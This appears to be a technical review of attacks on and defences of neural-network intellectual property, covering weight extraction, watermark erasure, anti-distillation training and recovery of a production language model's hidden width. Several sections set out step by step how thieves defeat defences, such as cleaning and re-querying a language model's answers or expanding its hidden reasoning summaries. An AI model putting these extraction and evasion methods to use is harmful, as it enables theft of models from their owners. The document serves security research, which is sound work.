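The redundant layers of Chabanne and colleagues came before Train to Defend, although the latter paper's title calls it the first defence against these attacks. Train to Defend may be the first defence that its inventors tested against an actual attack. In NC State's press release *Researchers Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI* (2025), Aysu refers to a "barrier of similarity" and predicts that people will eventually find a way around such measures.

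### Why the old attack failed

Wu and colleagues checked whether similar neurons really switch together. In the example above, the first neuron switches at the point (0.5, 0), where the second neuron's sum is 2 · 0.5 − 1.02 = −0.02. A step along x₁ changes that sum by twice the length of the step, so the second neuron switches only if the step is longer than 0.01. The thief chooses the step and can make it shorter. In general, when a thief takes a step of size ε in the direction δ from a point where one neuron switches, another neuron j switches as well only if

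|zⱼ| < ε |wⱼ · δ|,

where zⱼ is the sum of neuron j at that point. Similar weights alone do not make zⱼ small.

Wu and colleagues ran the attack's search on six protected MNIST networks that Kurian and Aysu had released, and found 1,012 critical points. Around each point they tried 1,571 directions at five step sizes, about 1.59 million measurements per size. They used the true weights to count how many first-layer neurons switched in each measurement. At the three smallest sizes, up to about 0.00003, at most one neuron switched in any measurement. At 0.0001, more than one switched in 15 measurements, all in the same network. At 0.001, this happened in about 1% of measurements overall, and in 3.4% in the worst network.

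The thief was therefore measuring individual neurons correctly, and the old attack failed at the next step, when it grouped the measurements by neuron. That step divides each measured list of weights by one of its entries and counts how many of the resulting ratios agree between lists. With 784 inputs, ten agreeing ratios are enough for a match, even if the other 774 differ.

For example, suppose the thief has measured (2, 4, 6, 8) at one point and (1, 2, 3, 9) at another. Dividing each list by its first entry gives (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 2, 3, 9). A rule that requires only three matching entries wrongly assigns both points to the same neuron, although the last entries are far apart. The attack also groups points that are connected through a series of matches, so one false match can merge two whole groups.

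The old rule made no false matches in unprotected networks, but in protected ones it made 83 for a layer of 8 neurons and 50,074 for a layer of 64. In each protected network, it put all the first layer's neurons into one group. Kurian and Aysu had also seen the attack stall at the grouping stage, but they attributed this to neurons that share a signature. They acknowledged that the defence does not improve theoretical security.

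The false matches may come largely from the borders of MNIST pictures, which are nearly always black. A weight on a black pixel doesn't affect the network's answer, so the ordinary training error doesn't change it, and even a very weak penalty can make the neurons' weights for that pixel more similar. The penalty strengths (λ) that Kurian and Aysu needed fit this explanation. They needed a λ between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶ on MNIST, and one 1,000 to 100,000 times larger for networks of the same size trained on random data, which has no such borders.

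### A better way to group the measurements

Wu and colleagues replaced the old rule with one called SimBreak, which compares all the entries at once. For two measured lists p and q, it finds the single scale factor s that brings them closest together, and then calculates how much difference remains:

s = (p · q) / (q · q), misfit = ‖p − sq‖ / ‖p‖.

For (2, 4, 6, 8) and (1, 2, 3, 9), the best factor is 100/95, or about 1.05, and the misfit is 0.35. For (2, 4, 6, 8) and (1, 2, 3, 4), the best factor is 2 and the misfit is zero, so both could come from the same neuron. SimBreak then applies the same factor to the biases. This distinguishes neurons such as 2x₁ + x₂ − 1 and 2x₁ + x₂ − 3, which have identical weights but different parallel lines as boundaries.

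With the new rule, the attack recovered the signatures of all first-layer neurons in all six networks, where the old rule had recovered none. The relative error was at most 2^−22.27, or about one part in five million. The attack needed only about 27 critical points for the smallest network and 200 for the largest.

Wu and colleagues recovered the signatures of the protected layer, but not its signs or any later layer, so they did not copy a whole protected network. Recovering the signs could still be difficult, because Kurian and Aysu also meant the defence to hinder that step. The thief has to nudge one neuron more than the others, which is difficult if they all respond almost identically. The attack that Kurian and Aysu tested could try every combination of signs for about ten uncertain neurons, but not for many more. Newer methods of finding signs might do better, but nobody in this exchange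 tested them on a protected network. Wu and colleagues also left out the networks trained on random data, which had the strongest penalties.

A stronger penalty is unlikely to make the defence work. The thief can measure weights to within a few ten-millionths, so neurons would have to be extremely similar before SimBreak failed to distinguish them. Together, neurons that similar contribute little more than one neuron would, and the thief can give them all the same signature. When the grouping is ambiguous, Wu and colleagues suggest copying the network once for each plausible grouping and keeping the copy whose answers match the original's.

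Combining the penalty with rounded answers may be worth testing, because rounding forces a thief to take longer steps, which cross more boundaries. But even at the longest step Wu and colleagues tried, at least 96% of the measurements in every network crossed only one boundary. An owner who retrains with the penalty can count on protection only from published attack code that nobody has updated.

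### MimosaNet: making the weights too fragile to alter

A thief who has copied a network's weights from a device may want to alter them, because the owner could otherwise compare the two networks and prove the theft. Altering the weights a little usually does little damage. When Szentannai and colleagues added 5% random noise to the weights of an ordinary MNIST network, it lost at most 0.2% of its accuracy. *MimosaNet* presents a way to remove this tolerance without changing the network's answers. The thief can still run the copied network, but any attempt to disguise it should ruin it.

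One part of the method splits a neuron into pieces that nearly cancel out. The two-neuron network from the first section is

f(x) = 3 · ReLU(2x − 1) + 5 · ReLU(−x + 4),

and f(1) = 18. The owner can replace the first term with two much larger ones:

3 · ReLU(2x − 1) = 1,000,003 · ReLU(2x − 1) − 1,000,000 · ReLU(2x − 1)

At x = 1 both copies output 1, so the difference is still 3. If the thief raises the weight of 1,000,003 by 0.001%, it becomes about 1,000,013. The difference then rises from 3 to 13, and the network's answer from 18 to 28.

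Identical copies would be easy to spot, so Szentannai and colleagues also divide the incoming weights unequally and solve a system of linear equations for the outgoing ones. They look for solutions in which the weights differ in size by a factor of about a million. In a small demonstration, they turned two hidden neurons into four, and the largest outgoing weight grew from 9 to more than 5,000. Random noise of 1% then spread the two outputs nine to ten times as widely as before.

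### Neurons that cancel each other out

The other part of the method adds deceptive neurons, whose contributions add up to zero. An owner might add this pair to the example network:

10,000 · ReLU(x + 2) − 10,000 · ReLU(x + 2)

At x = 1 each neuron outputs 3, so the pair contributes 30,000 − 30,000 = 0 and the answer is still 18. If the thief adds 0.1% noise to one incoming weight, the first neuron becomes ReLU(1.001x + 2), which outputs 3.001 and contributes 30,010. The pair then adds 10 to the answer, making it 28, so the error is more than half the size of the correct answer.

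Szentannai and colleagues recommend splitting the deceptive neurons as well and mixing the pieces with those of real neurons. They admit that a thief can still recognise the resulting groups, because the neurons in each group share the same bias. But they argue that the thief cannot tell which members of a group are fake without trying exponentially many combinations.

The researchers tested the method on an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons, which reached 98.4% accuracy. They added between 9 and 72 neurons, two-thirds of them deceptive, and averaged every result over 25 runs. Noise of less than 1% was enough to reduce the altered networks' accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing among ten digits. Accuracy began to fall when the noise reached about one ten-millionth of the weights. Further training had the same effect. With every training method they used, the network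 stayed accurate only if its weights changed by no more than about one ten-millionth on average.

This fragility also affects honest users. The usual 32-bit number format rounds each weight by up to about 0.000006% of its value, which is close to the level where accuracy starts to fall. The 16-bit format rounds by up to about 0.05%, thousands of times more. An owner who compressed the model to run on a phone would probably break it, yet Szentannai and colleagues intended the method for networks on small devices.

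The thief can also rescale and reorder the neurons, which changes the weights without changing the answers. Rescaling by a factor of two causes no rounding errors, because computers store numbers in binary. Szentannai and colleagues wanted to use the numerical distance between the two sets of weights as evidence, but these changes make the distance large, so it is no longer evidence of theft.

In the last experiment, on distillation, Szentannai and colleagues generated a million random inputs, recorded the altered networks' outputs, and trained new networks to reproduce the behaviour of selected hidden layers. The table gives the best accuracy they reached.

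| Neurons added | Copy with 32 hidden neurons | 48 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 64% | 65% | 69% | 71% |
| 18 | 12% | 14% | 15% | 17% |
| 36 | 10% | 11% | 10% | 13% |
| 72 | 11% | 9% | 10% | 10% |

The paper concludes that the method also resists distillation. But the table has no row for the original network, so it is unclear how much the random inputs contributed to distillation's failure. A sensible thief would use pictures of digits and the network's final answers, which the added neurons don't change.

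### Using the same neurons to erase a watermark

A thief can also use splitting and cancelling to hide a stolen network from its owner. Many owners embed a watermark in the weights, a secret message that they can read later if a court gives them access to a suspect's model. To read it, the owner typically takes the weights of a certain layer in a fixed order and multiplies them by a secret table of numbers. Each positive result stands for a 1 and each negative result for a 0.

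Suppose the relevant weights are (0.5, −0.2, 0.4) and one row of the secret table is (1, 2, −1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.3, so the bit is 0. If the thief inserts a neuron with weight 0.9 after the first neuron, the weights become (0.5, 0.9, −0.2, 0.4). The first three weights now give 0.5 + 1.8 + 0.2 = 2.5, so the bit is 1. As long as the new neuron's effects cancel out, the network's answers don't change.

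Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, tried this on nine published watermarking schemes. They used three kinds of "dummy neurons":

- NeuronZero adds neurons whose incoming or outgoing weights are all zero. These are easy to find.
- NeuronClique adds a group with the same incoming weights and with outgoing weights that sum to zero, much like MimosaNet's deceptive neurons.
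- NeuronSplit replaces a real neuron with several copies whose outgoing weights sum to the original's.

The thief then shuffles the neurons, rescales them and pads the kernels. None of this takes training, data or knowledge of the watermark. For most of the nine schemes, the procedure for reading the watermark no longer ran because the layer was the wrong size. Yan and colleagues therefore gave the owner a repair step that discards the weakest neurons until the size fits, but adding fewer than 5% more neurons was usually still enough to make the message unreadable. All the networks performed exactly as well as before. In one test, the embedded text "this is my signature" came out as gibberish, with 51.25% of its bits wrong.

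MimosaNet has very large weights because it is meant to make the network fragile. A thief who wants to erase a watermark prefers a robust network, and can choose dummy weights that look like the network's other weights.

### Finding and removing the added neurons

Neurons with proportional incoming weights are easy to merge. *Adaptive Neuron Apoptosis for Accelerating Deep Learning on Large Scale Systems* (2016) had already used this fact to make networks smaller. Yan and colleagues turned it into a procedure for removing dummy neurons:

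1. Rescale each neuron's incoming weights to the same length, and put neurons with matching weights in one group.
2. Merge each group into a single neuron, and add up the outgoing weights after correcting for the rescaling.
3. Delete any neuron whose outgoing weights are now zero.
4. Go on to the next layer.

Dummy neurons have to be removed from earlier layers first. They connect to the dummy neurons in the next layer with random weights, so the later neurons' incoming weights don't look proportional until the earlier dummy neurons are gone.

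In the example network with MimosaNet's changes, the two copies of ReLU(2x − 1) merge into one with weight 1,000,003 − 1,000,000 = 3. The two copies of ReLU(x + 2) merge into one with weight zero, so the thief deletes that neuron. This leaves the original network, which tolerates noise as well as it did before MimosaNet's changes. The thief doesn't have to work out which neurons are fake, and so avoids the exponential search that Szentannai and colleagues relied on to protect the network.

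Yan and colleagues designed the procedure to recover watermarks and did not test it on MimosaNet, where it would need some changes. In MimosaNet's small demonstration, the neurons that replace an original neuron have weights that are only nearly proportional. A neuron with the weights (−1, 7) becomes two neurons with weights in the ratios −1 to 7.05 and −1 to 7.01. A test for exactly proportional weights would miss this pair, and adding up their outgoing weights, which are in the thousands, could magnify the small difference. A thief could instead keep one neuron from each group and fit new outgoing weights to the stolen network's hidden values. This is an ordinary linear fit, and the thief can generate as many examples as needed.

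The procedure was less useful to the owner of a watermark. It removed all the dummy neurons, but none of the nine watermarks became readable, because the thief had also rescaled the neurons and the merged network does not show their original scale. Yan and colleagues expected that an owner who still had the original network could restore the neurons' order and scale by comparing the two networks. Li, Wang and Zhu (2021) had already proposed putting shuffled neurons back in order before reading a watermark, in *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment*.

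*Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a more thorough tool called CANON. It runs the suspect network on test inputs and groups neurons that activate on the same inputs. Within each group, it finds neurons with proportional outputs and merges or deletes them as Yan and colleagues do. It also corrects every later layer that uses those outputs, which matters in networks with branches, such as ResNet. CANON tolerates small deviations, so it may work better than an exact comparison for a thief trying to clean up a MimosaNet.

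On four image networks trained on MNIST, CANON restored all nine watermarks after every variant of the attack, usually in well under a minute. It changed nothing in ResNet-18 networks that had no dummy neurons, so ordinary training does not seem to produce such groups by chance. But these successes depend on comparing the repaired network with the clean original. Jiang and colleagues also report a fallback check for when that comparison is unavailable or fails, and its scores stayed near 50% for eight of the nine schemes, about what random bits would give. An owner who relies on a watermark should therefore keep an untouched copy of the network.

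*MeMark* (2026) reports a similar result for spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses. After the researchers widened a layer from 128 channels to 256 without changing the network's answers, reading the watermark directly got 56.2% of its bits wrong. Matching the channels with those of an earlier protected copy reduced the error to zero, while the error for an unrelated network was still 53.1%.

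An owner considering MimosaNet can use these tools to test it before release by merging the neurons, refitting the outgoing weights if necessary, and then adding 1% noise. If the merged network is still accurate, a thief can alter it as freely as the original.

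## Changing the model to resist imitation of its answers

MimosaNet, like the disguises, masks and redundant layers, changes a network's answers little or not at all, so a thief can still train a surrogate on them. To hinder that thief, the owner has to change the answers, which honest customers also receive. Since 2021, several teams have retrained models so that their answers stay correct but are poor data for training a surrogate. In their experiments, a surrogate trained on everything the model returns loses a lot of accuracy, but one trained on only the useful part often loses much less.

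### Imitation bypasses a lock on the weights

Some chip designers build a network into hardware and lock it with a secret key. Grailoo, Abideen and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Distillation-based Attacks on Neural Network IP*, point out that a thief with one working chip can imitate the network without the key by feeding the chip inputs, recording its predictions and training a surrogate on them. When the researchers locked one layer at a time, the surrogate's accuracy still rose with the number of queries. They found no set of weights small enough to lock with little overhead and important enough to stop the copying.

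They proposed reducing the precision of the class scores instead, for example to 5 bits. This lowered the surrogate's accuracy by at least 15% on every dataset. But surrogates did better when the chip returned only its top class. Reducing the precision doesn't change the top class, so a thief can discard the scores and train on that class alone. The same objection applies to most of the designs below, because a correct answer is a good training label.

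Companies now treat imitation as a routine threat. In February 2026, Anthropic made its accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and Google's threat intelligence group published a report on distillation. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek had automated its access and sent queries through disguised third-party routers, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026). These are the companies' own accounts, and earlier allegations against DeepSeek drew a rebuttal, according to *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026).

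### The nasty teacher and its defeat

The first defence of this kind used the fact that a student learns from a teacher's wrong classes as well as its right one. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, trained a "nasty teacher" that still puts the correct class first but gives misleading probabilities to the others. They started with an ordinary trained network A and trained a second network T to minimise

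L_task − ωτ² · D(T, A),

where L_task is again the training error and ω sets the strength of the defence. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which measures how far one list of probabilities p is from another list q. The minus sign rewards T for disagreeing with A.

The temperature τ controls how much the wrong classes count. A network turns its score zᵢ for each class into a probability proportional to exp(zᵢ/τ), so a higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. Suppose a nasty teacher gives a photograph of a husky the scores 10 for "husky", 9 for "lorry" and 2 for "wolf". At a temperature of 4, the probabilities are 52%, 41% and 7%, so a student trained to match them learns to treat huskies as more similar to lorries than to wolves.

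The change barely affects accuracy for honest users. A "nasty" ResNet-18, modified to resist imitation, reached 94.56% on CIFAR-10 and 77.42% on CIFAR-100, compared with 95.13% and 77.44% for the ordinary version. Student models that imitated it did worse than those trained on the true labels alone, and some failed completely.

A year later, Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling the Undistillable*, got around the defence in two ways. In one, the thief raises the temperature and then mixes in the true label. At a temperature of 50, the three probabilities in the example become 35%, 35% and 30%, so "lorry" no longer stands out from "wolf". Mixing these equally with the true label gives the student a target of 68% husky, 17% lorry and 15% wolf.

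The other attack uses the defence's own training method. The thief trains a model to be accurate but to disagree with the nasty teacher, then another to disagree with that model, and so on. Each model's outputs have different misleading peaks, so averaging the outputs shrinks the peaks. The table shows the accuracy of students that learned from a ResNet-18.

| Dataset and student | True labels only | Ordinary teacher | Nasty teacher | Nasty, high temperature | Nasty, averaged models |
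|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 89.58% | 89.30% | 31.73% | 90.03% | 90.48% |
| CIFAR-10, ShuffleNetV2 | 91.03% | 91.17% | 79.73% | 91.61% | 91.93% |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 | 68.90% | 72.75% | 3.15% | 71.01% | 71.06% |
| CIFAR-100, ShuffleNetV2 | 71.43% | 74.43% | 63.67% | 74.04% | 75.23% |

The drop to 3.15% is less impressive than it looks, because this thief had the original training images and their labels and could have reached 68.90% without stealing anything. Copying the ordinary teacher added less than four points to that, and the attacks recovered more than half of this gain on CIFAR-100. A thief without labels gains more from the attack. In that setting, raising the temperature increased ShuffleNetV2's accuracy from 64.41% to 74.17% on CIFAR-100.

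### HoneypotNet: planting a weakness in the surrogate

*HoneypotNet* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is designed to make a surrogate recognisable rather than to prevent the theft. It replaces an image network's final layer with a "honeypot layer" and leaves the rest unchanged. The new layer gives ordinary pictures their usual answers, but its probabilities also train a surrogate to react to a secret patch, the trigger. The surrogate should then assign the same wrong class to any picture with the patch.

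The thief uses clean pictures, so the owner can't slip the trigger into the thief's training data. The owner instead rehearses the theft 30 times, with three steps each time:

1. Train a small stand-in surrogate on the honeypot layer's answers.
2. Adjust the patch until it pushes the stand-in towards the chosen class.
3. Retrain the honeypot layer to keep its normal answers and to react to the patch in the same way.

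The layer's probabilities gradually acquire the weakness that the patch exploits. Wang and colleagues tested the result against several known attacks. The figures below are for Knockoff Nets with 30,000 queries.

| Dataset | Surrogate's accuracy, no defence | Surrogate's accuracy, HoneypotNet | Trigger works on surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.96% | 82.28% | 59.35% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.66% | 50.59% | 85.71% |
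| CUB200 (birds) | 61.25% | 60.04% | 78.31% |
| Caltech256 (objects) | 73.25% | 69.03% | 79.13% |

The trigger also worked at least 78% of the time on surrogates trained on only the top class, so discarding the probabilities doesn't remove it. A detection tool and a method for pruning suspicious neurons also failed. The paper plots the protected network's accuracy for honest users on CIFAR-10 at different patch sizes, but gives no table of that accuracy for the four datasets.

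The trigger is more useful as evidence of theft than as a deterrent. Wang and colleagues expect thieves to abandon their surrogates because the owner can make them fail at will. That seems optimistic, since the thief's customers send pictures without the patch, and for them the surrogate works almost as well as one copied from an undefended network. To test a suspect model, the owner sends it patched pictures and measures the share it assigns to the chosen class. A suggested threshold is 10%, and surrogates of undefended networks scored about 2% at most. An owner should also try the patch on networks that someone else trained independently, because patches that fool one network often fool others.

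### Dynamic Neural Fortresses: sending strange pictures out early

Luan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Neural Fortresses*, try to give thieves worse answers than customers without identifying either. They add several small classifiers, called exits, along an image network whose original weights stay fixed. A picture reaches the exits in order, and the first one that is confident enough gives the answer. With a threshold of 90%, for example, the first exit answers if it gives "cat" 97%, but passes the picture on if it gives "cat" 40%.

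Training makes the early exits unsure about pictures like the owner's own and overconfident about unfamiliar ones. One penalty raises the entropy of each exit's probabilities for familiar pictures and lowers it for unfamiliar ones. Entropy, −Σ p log p, is highest when all classes are equally likely. A second penalty makes the features of unfamiliar pictures keep irrelevant detail and lose the information that would predict the label. As a result, the network tends to classify unfamiliar pictures at an early exit and get them wrong.

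In the table, the thief uses a ResNet-18 for the two CIFAR datasets, a ResNet-50 for birds and a large vision transformer for ImageNet200. Each cell gives accuracy without and with the defence.

| Dataset | Honest users | Surrogate trained on probabilities | Surrogate trained on top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.91% / 94.34% | 87.36% / 53.91% | 84.67% / 76.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.71% / 78.73% | 58.72% / 18.03% | 72.57% / 52.98% |
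| CUB200 | 81.18% / 80.13% | 55.49% / 15.32% | 31.29% / 16.01% |
| ImageNet200 | 91.55% / 91.50% | 73.35% / 56.03% | 63.57% / 48.95% |

A thief can choose whichever attack works better in each case. On CIFAR-10, that reduces the defence's effect from 33 percentage points to 11, because the attack that uses only the top class still reaches 76.51%. On CIFAR-100, the best attack still falls substantially, from 72.57% to 52.98%.

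The bird results probably overstate how well the defence works, because the thief queried the classifier with Caltech256, a collection of photographs of all kinds of objects, even though photographs of birds are easy to find. Luan and colleagues also tested one attack that starts from pictures like the owner's. Its surrogates reached 40.60% when the model returned probabilities and 44.20% when it returned only the top class, lower than with any other defence they compared. But that attack dates from 2017, and a current attack with realistic pictures would be a harder test.

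They also tested two adaptive attacks, in which the thief copies the defence's entropy penalty or its early exits, and report that the defence still works. Both attacks change how the surrogate trains, not which answers it trains on. An early exit saves computation, so a quick answer is more likely to be bad, and a thief could time the responses and throw away the quick ones. The owner could delay quick answers to hide the difference.

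### DOGe: making a language model's reasoning hard to learn from

Language models that reason write out intermediate steps before the answer, and those steps are what a thief most wants to copy. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, make them harder to learn from by retraining only the final layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into probabilities for the next token. The training objective resembles the nasty teacher's:

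L_task − λ · D(teacher, proxy).

The proxy is a small language model that stands in for the thief's. Where a small model would most likely write "so", the retrained layer might lead the model to write "perhaps" or start another check. The first term of the training objective keeps the final answer correct, and the second applies only to the reasoning. The owner needs only 100 training steps, and the model runs as fast as before.

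Li and colleagues retrained a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then distilled the retrained model into two smaller models that were not used in the retraining. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Test | Protected teacher | Llama-3.2-1B student | Gemma-3-1B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +1.5 | −12.9 | −22.7 |
| MATH (competition problems) | +0.8 | −20.8 | −20.4 |
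| ARC (science questions) | −2.4 | −18.9 | −31.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | −0.1 | −9.0 | −39.0 |

The paper doesn't make clear what baseline the students' losses are measured against. It describes the "original" student in one place as distilled from the unprotected teacher and in another as not distilled at all. If the original student was distilled, the figures show how much of the theft's value the defence removed. If it wasn't, they show that the thief would have done better not to distil from the protected teacher, but not how much a successful theft would have gained.

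The defense also degrades the reasoning that honest users read. Li and colleagues used another language model to evaluate 30 samples from each test, and it classified between 19% and 31% of them as unnatural. In one failure, the reasoning mixed languages and made no sense, although the answer was right. The strength λ is hard to set. At a third of the default value, the protection was modest, and at about three times the default, the performance of both teacher and student fell to near zero.

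The DOGe paper suggests that the method could also protect models with released weights. That is doubtful, because DOGe changes only the last layer, and a thief who has the other layers can train a new one. The same applies to HoneypotNet. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) describes another way to retrain a language model so that other models learn poorly from it. Retraining Qwen3-8B this way changed each of the seven scores the paper lists by less than 0.03.

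### When the thief cleans the answers or keeps training

DOGe has not been tested against a thief who adapts. Libon and colleagues found that its designers, like those of several similar defences, assumed a thief who asks each question once and trains on whatever answer comes back. *The Distillation Game* (2026) makes the same criticism of DOGe and proposes a student model that gives more weight to the most useful answers.

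The best evidence of how much a thief can gain by adapting to a defence comes from antidistillation sampling, a related method that changes how the model picks each token but not its weights. In the original test, it cut the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%. Libon and colleagues then improved the attack in small steps. Deleting repeated passages from the answers recovered much of the student's loss. When the thief also asked again after wrong answers, using twice as many queries as there were questions, the student recovered almost fully at the defence's three weakest settings. Making every answer begin with the word "First", which some services allow, added about five percentage points to the student's accuracy.

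Javaheri and colleagues tested whether protection lasts when the student is trained further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training favours its correct attempts. A serious competitor would probably take this extra step. Students of mildly protected teachers did worse right after distillation, but the extra training closed almost the whole gap. They also ended up better than a model that had the extra training without any distillation. Only the strongest setting had a lasting effect, and it cut the teacher's accuracy by 86%. The student in this test had half a billion weights, so the result may not apply to large models.

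Cleaning doesn't always work. In *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), a tool that rewrites whole paragraphs failed to remove a defence based on changes of style, and the student still did badly. A service can also hide its full reasoning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return summaries instead, but Javaheri and colleagues used a weak model to expand summaries back into full reasoning. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the expanded text improved about as much as students trained on the original.

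A claim that a defence works means little without a description of what the thief can do. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, which proposes a common threat model and a framework for comparing attacks on image classifiers. For language models, Libon and colleagues ask designers to state how many queries the thief can make, how many different questions the thief has, and what the service accepts and returns. Computation on the thief's own machines should be treated as unlimited. They also suggest a minimum for the number of queries the test allows. If the defence makes the model less accurate, honest users will repeat questions that went wrong, so the thief should be allowed at least as many repeats.

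Account limits and monitoring complement these defences by making the extra queries harder for a thief to make. An owner should also compare the thief's surrogate with one trained on final answers alone, and with whatever the thief could build without stealing.

### How a language model's answers reveal its width

A language model's scores can also reveal part of its architecture. The final layer multiplies a list of hidden numbers by a table of weights to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. The hidden list is much shorter than the vocabulary, so the scores can't vary freely. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this constraint to measure the length of the hidden list, called the model's hidden width.

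Take a model with two hidden numbers, a and b, and a vocabulary of four words, whose scores are a, b, a + b and 2a − b. Three questions might produce:

| Hidden numbers | Scores |
|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| (−1, 3) | (−1, 3, 2, −5) |

The thief sees only the scores, but can tell from them that the third list is twice the first minus the second. Every further list will also be a combination of the first two. The number of independent lists, called the rank, is therefore 2, which is the hidden width. In a real model, rounding makes these relationships inexact, so the thief calculates how much the answers vary in each independent direction and looks for the point where the variation suddenly drops to almost nothing.

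Services rarely return the score of every token, but some listed the most likely tokens and let customers raise the score of any token. A thief could therefore bring each token into the list in turn and work out its original score. Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20 using this method to find that OpenAI's ada and babbage models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also recovered the final layer's weights, up to an unknown mixing of the hidden numbers. Many providers have since restricted access to scores.

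The researchers also discussed two changes to the model. One is to split the final layer in two with a nonlinear function such as ReLU in between, so that the scores are no longer weighted sums of the original hidden numbers. The layer in the middle has to be wider than the vocabulary, or the rank of the scores will reveal its width instead. This requires many more weights. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the new last layer would need more than 2.5 billion weights, compared with about 39 million in the final layer of the smallest GPT-2.

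The easier change adds fake hidden numbers that contain random noise. In the example, the owner could add a small random multiple of (−1, −1, 1, 0) to every list of scores. With the multiples 0.01, −0.02 and 0.01, the lists become (0.99, 1.99, 3.01, 0), (3.02, 1.02, 3.98, 5) and (−1.01, 2.99, 2.01, −5). The noise doesn't change the ranking of the words in any list, but the third list is no longer a combination of the first two, so the model seems to have a width of 3. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2's 768 hidden numbers look like 1,024.

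However, fresh noise lets a thief find a false direction by asking the same question twice. Subtracting one list of scores from the other cancels the real scores and leaves a multiple of (−1, −1, 1, 0). Enough repeats would reveal all the false directions. To prevent this, the owner could compute the noise from the question and a secret key, so that the same question always gets the same noise.

Luan and colleagues report that early exits also defeat the attack. They sent 300 pictures to a network whose five exits had widths of 80, 100, 120, 140 and 160, and the attack returned a width of 137. But 300 pictures spread evenly over five exits would give each exit only 60, and 60 answers can't reveal a width of 80 or more. A thief could send thousands of pictures, sort the answers by response time and measure each exit separately.
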